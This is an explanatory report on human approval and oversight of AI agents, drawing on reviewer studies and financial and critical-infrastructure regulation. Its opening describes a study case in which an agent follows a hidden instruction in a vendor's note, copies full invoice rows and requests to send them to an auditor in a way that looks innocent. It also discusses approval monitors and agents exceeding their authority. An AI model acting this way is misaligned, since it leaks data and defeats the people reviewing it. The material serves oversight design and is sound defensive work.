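Better information can make a large difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows a hidden instruction in a vendor's note and copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

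Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from scenarios of this general kind, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
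| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last prompt, reviewers read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The prompt also quoted the user's instruction, showed the exact action and linked to the recorded events supporting this statement. Reviewers had to judge whether the action was allowed. All the facts in the prompt came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's own account.

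Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the evidence. The final step may have added nothing, since its estimated effect was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, the two fullest prompts gave the same result, with reviewers approving seven of 30 such requests under each. Bad requests were also far more common in the study than in a finance department, where reviewers would see fewer of them and have more reason to stop checking.

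A clearer display can make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

In Yan's experiment, some participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than when participants were asked every time. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

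Changing when the agent asks may work better. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) weighed the interruption of a check against the work an unnoticed error would spoil, to calculate where in a long task a check would save the most time. Among 48 participants, these intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% preferred them. When an invoice has no order number, the invoice agent could likewise ask the manager to confirm the probable order before it writes to the supplier about the details.

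An automated check can also decide which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' coding agents. At that rate, 400 payments a day would produce one or two false alarms. The check doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Hossain and colleagues suggest that when a monitor lacks the evidence to decide, it should send the case to a person with a note of what is missing.

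For the €14,300 invoice, the manager's screen could show "This would pay €1,400 more than the order", with the order and delivery record one click away and a refuse button as prominent as the approve button. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. The manufacturer could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally ask the manager to approve a fake payment, which the accounting system would never send, even if approved. If the manager approves three fakes out of four, the finance director will know that giving the manager more payments to approve won't make the company safer.

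## Human approval in financial regulation

Share trading involved too many decisions for people to review long before companies had AI agents. Trading software can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, and the rules don't require anyone to approve each order. Instead, people approve the software before a firm uses it, any exceptions to its limits, and the firm's controls as a whole. These rules bind investment firms and brokers, not the manufacturer, but they are a useful precedent because they cover software that commits large sums without a person approving each order.

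### What a person has to approve

| What a person approves | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A transaction | A supervisor at a US broker approves a customer's investment in a private credit fund | Every investment |
| A system | Someone chosen by senior management authorises a new trading algorithm | Every launch and substantial update |
| An exception to a limit | A designated person releases an order that the firm's controls blocked | In exceptional cases |
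| The firm's controls | A US broker's chief executive certifies that they comply with the rules | Once a year |

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, highlighted the private credit approval as a practice, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The other three are legal requirements.

At the manufacturer, the finance director approved the invoice agent as a system by deploying it, and the accounts payable manager approves exceptions, such as the €14,300 invoice. Nobody there signs off the controls as a whole. Approving transactions takes more work as their number grows, but a firm may be able to double its trading without any extra approval of its software.

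### Signing off a trading algorithm

Under EU law, trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines something about an order, such as its price, quantity or timing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the detailed requirements, supplementing MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services.

A person designated by senior management must authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must first test the algorithm away from the live market. The firm must also set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of trading venues it uses. The firm records every material change to the software, including when it happened, who made it and who approved it.

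The regulation also applies separation of duty to whole departments. Trading desks must be separate from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must always be able to reach the people who can stop the algorithms.

The rules depend heavily on what counts as a substantial update. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, includes any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include changing the decision rules, replacing a data feed, altering the logic of the kill switch and retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material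 change that nobody has tested.

By that standard, the invoice agent would need a new authorisation whenever it got a new model or tool, and probably after most edits to its standing instructions. This could be difficult if a vendor hosts the model and updates it without notice. ESMA holds the firm responsible even when it uses someone else's algorithm, and expects outsourcing contracts to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent. A company that buys an agent could ask for the same right, along with advance notice of model changes.

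### When a trader approves each order

Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out. ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading under MiFID II if an algorithm has determined the price or quantity, even though the definition refers to "limited or no human intervention". A firm in this position still needs the tests, limits, monitoring and means of stopping required for algorithmic trading.

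The regulation is more lenient when a person carries out the trade. In the introductory text, the European Commission exempts an algorithm from the testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people execute the orders by non-automated means. The distinction seems sensible because someone who has to enter an order is more likely to notice a strange quantity than someone who clicks "approve" on a list.

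During trading, the regulation requires someone to make an individual decision when the firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, or when a strategy has run so many times that the system has disabled it. Otherwise, orders within the limits can go to the market without anyone's approval.

EU law relies on approval of the trading system, together with limits, an emergency stop and records, instead of approval of each order. It also requires people to monitor trading as it happens, review changes and assess the whole arrangement every year. A company that copied only the technical controls would have much weaker oversight than the law requires.

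### Limits and who may override them

Before an order reaches a trading venue, the firm's software must check it against several limits. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle counts how many times a strategy has run and, after a set number, disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

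ESMA divides these controls into hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block stops the order. A trader may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Risk management and compliance must take part in any change to that limit. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it alone.

A soft block warns the trader as an order approaches a limit, and the trader may override it. ESMA recommends making the override take some effort, such as entering the order's details again. That might also help with payment approvals, since a manager who has to type "€14,300" must at least read the amount.

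The regulation allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the order and a designated person has to authorise it. At the manufacturer, by contrast, the accounts payable manager can release a €14,300 payment alone. The manufacturer has only about eight payments a day above €10,000, so it could add a second check for these.

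Trading software often divides a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, each of which may be well under the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to the parent as well as to each child, and to check that the children don't add up to more than the parent. The manufacturer's limit on the total paid per invoice follows the same principle. ESMA's check on the total also catches software stuck in a loop.

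### Watching the market and cancelling orders

The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor algorithmic trading in real time. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent enough for the risk role. It also doubts that an IT department has the power to challenge a trader. The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.

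The manufacturer can manage with slower monitoring because its payments wait in a queue until 16:00. An order on an exchange may execute almost immediately, and the firm can't withdraw an executed order.

The regulation's emergency stop, called "kill functionality", covers only unexecuted orders. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of these orders immediately, at any or all of the venues it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it couldn't cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

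ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with several trading systems to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, but a single decision by the firm must be able to result in the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. Under the same rule, the invoice agent could have separate controls for the payment queue and the mail system, but the organisation couldn't require the treasurer, the IT engineer and the head of purchasing to all agree before anything stopped.

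Cancelling orders can leave a firm with half-finished trades and risky positions. The firm therefore needs a policy for using the kill function and other ways to manage those trades and positions. It must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and it must test these arrangements every year.

### ESMA on AI in trading

Neither MiFID II nor Regulation 2017/589 specifically mentions AI, but ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 explains how to apply the existing rules to it. Under the briefing, supervisors should check whether a firm's yearly self-assessment takes account of its use of AI. Because the rules require compliance staff to understand the firm's algorithms, ESMA also concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

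A requirement to explain orders could be hard to satisfy with a large language model, because its written reasoning may not describe what caused an order, as with the invoice agent's payments. A firm could more easily explain which information the model receives, which outputs it may produce and what happens to each output. It is unclear whether supervisors would accept that as an explanation.

ESMA describes firms that use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals. Conventional software then turns those signals into orders, often with no human intervention. Firms are expected to consider the risks of these signals when they design their pre-trade limits, which puts the main safeguard outside the model.

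The EU AI Act treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but doesn't currently include AI-based trading in that category. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

### The US Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or that give others such access. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm above a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be designed to reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

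Only people and accounts the broker has approved in advance may use the systems that give access to the market. The broker must directly and exclusively control its financial limits, so it can't leave them to a customer. Staff who monitor trading must receive reports immediately after each trade. The rule doesn't require a person to approve individual orders.

| | EU Regulation 2017/589 | US Rule 15c3-5 |
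|---|---|---|
| Approval of each order | Not required | Not required |
| Approval of new software | By a person designated by senior management | No named approver, but the SEC expects controls on installing new code |
| Automatic limits | Price, value, size, messages and repeated execution | Credit, capital, price, size and duplicates |
| Cancelling all orders | Explicitly required | Not mentioned |
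| Yearly approval of the controls | Senior management approves a validation report | The chief executive signs a certificate |

The US certificate confirms that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has carried out its yearly review. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

Europe's yearly approval involves more people than the US certificate. In the UK, which kept the EU regulation after Brexit, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires the risk management function to write a validation report. Internal audit, if the firm has it, then checks the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy any deficiencies it finds. The US certificate makes one person clearly accountable, but its value depends on what that person can learn from the reports supporting it. Knight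 Capital's chief executive signed such a certificate less than five months before the firm lost $460 million in one morning.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest US stock brokers and handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong on August 1, 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

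| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the function |
| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
| August 1, 8:01 | An internal system starts sending staff emails that mention "Power Peg disabled" |
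| August 1, 9:30 | The market opens, with 97 of these emails sent and nobody acting on them |
| Over about 45 minutes | Knight sends millions of unintended orders before it stops them |

Knight's order router split parent orders into child orders. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. On seven servers the flag started the new function, but on the eighth it started Power Peg. Without a working counter, the eighth server kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent order.

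Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code. They led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the orders continued.

Requiring a person to approve each order would not have prevented this. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so a person who checked them would have been right to approve them all. The problem was the child orders, which produced nearly 1,500 trades a second. Even an alert within five seconds, as the EU now requires, would have come after about 7,000 trades if they were evenly spread.

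The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring another technician to review the installation, and that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. This strongly supports requiring human approval when software changes. But sign-off by senior management might not have been enough, because a technician can still fail to install properly authorised code on one server. Somebody also has to check that the approved version is running. For the invoice agent, that means comparing its current model, instructions and tools with the versions the finance director approved.

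Knight's automatic limits had similar gaps. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The router didn't compare the orders it sent with the orders it received. Knight did know how to build an automatic shutdown, since one trading group had one for some strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

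Human monitoring didn't make up for this. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already. The screen also had no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, it was hard to tell where the growing positions had come from.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

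The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake, and all eight believed that Knight complied.

The reviews behind Knight's certificate looked mainly at whether existing controls worked as intended and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so better wording would not have protected the firm. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

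Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

### Where each item still needs approval

Payments are closer to the invoice agent's work, and the law sometimes requires a check on each one. For many online payments, EU law requires strong customer authentication, which uses at least two separate elements, such as a password and a phone. Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting code works only for that amount and payee, so changing either one after the payer has agreed makes the code invalid.

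Authentication confirms who agreed to what, but it doesn't test whether the payer made a good decision. A manager deceived by a forged invoice can still authenticate the payment. If an agent could read both the payer's password and the code sent to their phone, the bank would receive a valid authentication with no person involved.

A company can authorise a batch of payments with one code that covers the total amount and the specified payees. Banks may also skip this form of authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the national supervisor is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The manufacturer's automatic transfer at 16:00 could fall under that exception, in which case nobody would have to confirm its 400 payments one by one.

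Dual approval, in which one person enters a payment and another releases it, is often set by company policy or a bank's contract, but it can still have legal consequences. In Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth, decided by a US appeals court in 2014, criminals had used a customer's login to send $440,000 abroad. The customer had declined the bank's offer of dual approval, and the court held that the customer had to bear the loss. A company that gives both logins to software may meet the bank system's requirements but lose most of the protection.

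In the US, FINRA's Rule 2210 has long required brokerage firms to have a qualified principal (a licensed supervisor) approve many communications before sending them to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to smaller groups generally need supervision but not prior approval. A principal would normally have to approve an investment pitch before an agent sent it to 500 customers, but could approve the text once instead of reading 500 emails.

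Almazora reports that FINRA's private credit practice covers every customer subscription. Private credit funds often limit how much investors can withdraw, so a mistake can be hard to undo. Customers also make far fewer of these investments than a trading algorithm makes trades, so a supervisor can realistically consider each one.

### Records that supervisors can check

Rules that let software act without approval depend on good records of what it did. Under Regulation 2017/589, firms must reconcile their trading logs with records from trading venues, brokers and others. They must do this in real time if those parties supply their information in real time. The manufacturer could similarly compare its payment log with the bank's records throughout the day, instead of waiting for the next morning's statement.

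EU investment firms must keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years under Article 25 of MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II. The European Commission aligned the record-keeping period for high-frequency trading with that article. A supervisor can use the order records to trace an order to an algorithm, then use the software records to find who approved the latest change to that algorithm. The records don't need to name an approver for each order, because no one is required to approve individual orders.

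SEC Rule 17a-4 long required US brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, a broker may instead use a system that allows changes, as long as it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which someone can recreate the original record. The trail must include modifications and deletions and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible. A hash chain could help a broker prove that nobody had altered the trail, but the rule doesn't require one.

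The Market Access Rule requires a broker to preserve a written description of its risk controls, along with its supervisory procedures and yearly reviews. Agent logs usually lack such a description. Knight's was still incomplete a year after the rule took effect, and the SEC found that staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. The manufacturer would have the same difficulty if its auditor had to work out the invoice agent's limits from the settings of five systems.

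### What supervisors say about AI agents

Financial supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones. On November 24, 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A senior manager therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent made the decision. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial institutions that would also cover agents.

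Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's annual oversight report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in December 2025. The following month, FINRA published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by its chief regulatory operations officer, Ruppert. The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed their authority, and long chains of steps that are difficult to audit. Brokers were already exploring agents that develop trading strategies and execute trades, with varying degrees of human oversight. The post creates no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses.

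FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, suggests much tighter limits, including keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. It also suggests narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, which correspond closely to the three controls. Almazora reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

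These are suggestions, so a broker could still let an agent trade or make payments. A broker that followed them couldn't have an agent do everything the invoice agent does, since scheduling a payment requires access to a payment system. The agent could match invoices to orders and prepare the details, and an employee would then enter each payment. At 400 payments a day, that employee might soon start copying the agent's figures without checking them.

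## Human approval in critical-infrastructure regulation

A mistake at a power station or chemical plant can kill people. The rules for such plants deal separately with four powers: operating the controls, approving access and changes, ordering a shutdown, and acting automatically. A rule that lets software shut down a reactor doesn't also let it start one, so a company that wants to give an AI agent some of this work has to check which power is involved.

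### Licensed operators at a reactor

In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run a reactor as well as the plant. Under the licence conditions in 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators, licensed senior operators and supervised trainees may manipulate the controls.

In the eCFR, "controls" means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away). People without a licence may operate equipment that affects power indirectly, such as a pump that brings in colder water, but only with the knowledge and consent of the licensed operator at the controls. An agent that could change the pump's speed would presumably need the same consent, though the rule doesn't mention software.

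A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. A senior operator must stay in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls. A senior operator must also be at the plant for the initial start-up and for restarts after an unplanned shutdown. While workers load fuel or otherwise alter the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and may have no other duties. No similar rule protects the manufacturer's accounts payable manager from distraction, and the manager may approve payments between meetings.

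Changes to the plant go through a different set of people. Under the NRC's quality assurance criteria, the organisation that produced a safety-related design must normally approve any change to it. Someone other than the original designer must check the design, and nobody may inspect their own work. A plant can also set "hold points", where work stops until a designated representative consents. The people who check quality must have enough independence from cost and schedule to be free to refuse, a freedom that many approvers lack.

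### Emergencies and automatic shutdown

In an emergency, a nuclear plant may depart from a licence condition if doing so is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action that would give equivalent protection is immediately apparent. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that someone with greater authority may also give this approval.

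EU trading rules involve two parties in an override. But a reactor crew may not have time to find a second person, so the NRC's rule relies on someone already in the control room. An AI agent could suggest breaking a limit, but the senior operator would have to decide whether to do so.

A nuclear reactor can shut down without waiting for human approval. In a reactor trip, control rods enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Operators can trip the reactor by hand, but the NRC's design criteria (reproduced by CustomsMobile) require a protection system that acts automatically before the fuel exceeds its design limits.

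The criteria for this system would also suit an agent's emergency stop. No single failure may disable the protection, and staff must be able to test it while the reactor is running. It must be separate enough from the ordinary control system to keep working when that system fails. If it loses power or is disconnected, it must fail into a safe state or another state shown to be acceptable. Under the last criterion, the manufacturer's accounting system would hold the day's payments if it couldn't load its payment rules.

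Another NRC regulation, on CustomsMobile, covers the possibility that the trip itself fails. It requires pressurised water reactors (the most common US type) to have separate equipment of a different design that automatically starts a backup supply of water to carry heat away. The difference in design makes it less likely that one fault disables both systems, as it could with a maker and a checker that run on the same model.

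### Letting software refuse a demand

Part 53, the NRC's new set of reactor rules, gives automation a somewhat larger role. It was published on March 30, 2026, and took effect on April 29, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Plants that apply for a licence under Part 53 must still allow only licensed people to operate the controls, but the rules differ for load following, in which a reactor adjusts its output to match demand for electricity.

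Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a nuclear plant may adjust its output to follow demand, known as load following, if an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse any demand that might threaten safe operation. At least one of these safeguards must be in place. For example, if a request for more power arrives while a pump is out of service, software could refuse it without human approval. During load following, the plant is also exempt from the requirement that a licensed person monitor conditions whenever other equipment might affect the reactor's power.

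Part 53 treats some reactors as safe enough to rely less on their operators. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes plants with "self-reliant" safety features, which don't depend on people to carry out core safety functions. The NRC allows operators at these plants to work under a general licence instead of individual ones.

The load-following provision doesn't specify how an automated control system must work, so it doesn't explicitly exclude AI. Any such system would still have to fit within a plant design that the NRC has accepted. A language model that can answer the same question in two different ways would be hard to defend in a safety review, and conventional software could do the job with a few comparisons.

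### Certified operators on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. PER-003 requires the organisations that run the grid in real time to fill their operating positions with NERC-certified people, so an AI agent can advise an operator but can't hold the position. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, and power stations and others in the area must follow its instructions unless this would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible.

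Much of the grid runs without anyone approving individual actions. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. If the grid's frequency falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers, because a person couldn't decide quickly enough whom to cut off.

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the computers used to operate the power grid, with stricter rules for the more important systems. Three of the standards roughly correspond to the controls on an AI agent.

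| Standard | What the utility must do | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Authorise each person's access according to need, and remove a dismissed employee's remote access within 24 hours | An agent can do a great deal of harm in 24 hours |
| CIP-010 | Record a system's approved configuration and authorise changes to it | The agent's behaviour can change while the recorded configuration stays the same |
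| CIP-007 | Log successful and failed logins and any malware found, and keep the logs for at least 90 days | A login record doesn't show what the agent did afterwards |

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor can update a model without changing anything in the utility's recorded configuration, so the utility's process for approving changes under CIP-010 may never detect the update. Such an update would probably need a new authorisation under ESMA's broader test for trading algorithms. A utility could get most of that benefit by adding the model's version to its configuration record and refusing to run any other version.

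CIP-004 deals with access for people, so an agent that works through an engineer's account might appear to have the authorisation it needs. The records would then attribute the agent's actions to the engineer, the same fault that arises when an invoice agent uses the accounts payable manager's login.

### Shutdown at a chemical plant

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates processes that use large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Its rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires operators to be trained but not federally licensed. The employer must write down the conditions that require an emergency shutdown and assign responsibility for the shutdown to qualified operators.

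Restarting after an emergency shutdown needs its own written procedure. Before changing equipment, technology or procedures, the employer must consider the effect on safety and follow a written process that specifies who has to authorise the change. Replacing a part with an equivalent one is exempt. Giving an agent control of a valve would almost certainly require this process, even if the valve stayed the same.

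OSHA's rule leaves the details of automatic protection largely to engineering standards. The main one is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. These consist of sensors, a logic unit and devices such as shut-off valves. If the pressure in a tank passes a set limit, the logic unit closes the valve without waiting for an operator. The valve then normally stays closed until somebody resets the system. OSHA has accepted the US version of IEC 61511 as good engineering practice, though the standard isn't itself a law.

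A safety system of this kind must be independent enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in one doesn't disable the other. Staff may bypass it for maintenance only under controlled conditions, with other measures keeping the process safe during the bypass. The malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant was dangerous because it could reach this last line of defence. An agent that optimises the process should therefore have no permission to change the safety system's limits or switch on a bypass, however good the justification seems.

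### Whether stopping really needs less authority than starting

The three industries divide the four powers in similar ways.

| Power | Nuclear plant | Electricity grid | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the controls | Licensed operators | Certified operators | Trained employees |
| Approving changes | The original design organisation, with independent checks | People the utility authorises | People named in the employer's procedure |
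| Ordering a shutdown | Licensed operators | Certified operators, who can disconnect lines and customers | Qualified operators with assigned responsibility |
| Acting automatically | Reactor trip and emergency cooling | Protective relays | Safety instrumented system |

Critical-infrastructure rules seem to require an authorised person to start or change a process, but allow protective stops to happen automatically. A senior operator has to be present when a crew restarts a reactor after an unplanned trip, but the trip itself can happen without one. A chemical plant's safety system can close a valve automatically, but a person has to reset it.

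Several of the rules don't fit this pattern. A reactor's backup equipment protects it by starting a water supply, not by stopping anything. Automatic generation control changes the output of power stations all day without approval. Disconnecting a city's electricity is a stop, but members of the public can't trigger it. Even under California's refinery rule, most employees can only recommend a shutdown.

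It seems that equipment may act alone when it keeps a plant within, or returns it to, conditions that engineers have already analysed. People have to make the decision when a plant enters conditions that nobody has fully analysed, such as the first start-up, a restart after an unplanned trip, or an emergency that calls for breaking a licence condition.

The same test explains why the manufacturer lets more people impose a payment hold than lift one. The company has already worked out what a day's delay would do, but after a fault nobody can be sure the payments are right until someone has checked them.

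### When stopping is the danger

A halted system may still need something to keep it safe. A reactor produces about 6% of its full heat just after it shuts down, because its fission products keep decaying. The NRC's criteria therefore require a system that can remove this heat even if the plant loses either its own or its outside power supply. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power for their cooling, and all three melted down.

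A protective stop at one site can endanger other users of the electricity grid. Data centres protect their computers by switching to backup power when grid voltage becomes unreliable. In July 2024, a faulty transmission line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres using about 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical large reactor generates, left the grid almost simultaneously, according to NERC's review of the incident. The sudden surplus of power pushed up voltage and frequency, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. Nothing worse happened, but a larger loss could cause power stations to disconnect as well.

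Regulators have since treated this as a serious risk. NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, requiring action on losses of data-centre load (Utility Dive, *Trendline on Reliability*). In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). NERC and PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

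These measures concern AI data centres' use of electricity and give AI systems no authority to operate the grid. But they are a useful warning for anyone designing a stop for many agents at once. If one alert could halt the agents that control heating in 10,000 buildings, the stop would need to take effect in stages.

### Official advice on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the valves in a water-treatment plant. The most detailed official advice on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice explicitly covers AI agents and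 language models, but following it is voluntary.

CISA and the other agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop. They say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because a model can make up a plausible reading or explanation and may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements.

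The advice distinguishes AI that recommends actions from AI that takes them. An operator can put recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. CISA's example is a system that predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, using data it can read but not alter. This gives an engineer time to inspect the generator before deciding whether to replace a part.

When AI directly influences the controls, a problem can grow before anyone notices it. CISA recommends limits and independent sensor readings that trigger human involvement at predetermined points. This is sensible for a slow process, such as filling a reservoir, but a person can't approve corrections that a machine makes 20 times a second. In such cases, most of the protection has to come from conventional automatic systems.

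CISA doesn't rule out all independent action by AI, and notes that some modern industrial controllers already run small predictive models to balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Each model does one narrow job, unlike an agent that chooses its own steps. The agencies expect companies to use language models mostly in business systems, perhaps with data exported from the plant.

Much of the remaining advice resembles the controls on the invoice agent:

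- The plant should send data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent route into the plant's network.
- Logs should record the AI under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.
- If the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.
- Staff should keep practising manual operation and check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or the sound of a machine.

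The last item addresses automation bias as well as lost skills. CISA also warns that AI can produce false alarms, which distract operators and may cause unnecessary shutdowns. An AI monitor added to help a plant's operators could therefore leave them with less attention for real alarms.

The NRC's strategic plan for AI, published in 2023, describes levels of autonomy that range from machines assisting human decisions to machines deciding without human intervention. These levels are a planning tool and don't authorise a plant to use AI at any level. For now, Part 53 probably matters more to a company that wants greater automation, because it is binding and sets out what an automated system may do.

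### Montana's law and its missing off switch

Montana has a binding law on AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it requires very little. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), an organisation that deploys such a system must write a reasonable risk management policy. It may do so after deployment, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act doesn't require a means of stopping the AI or human approval of its actions.

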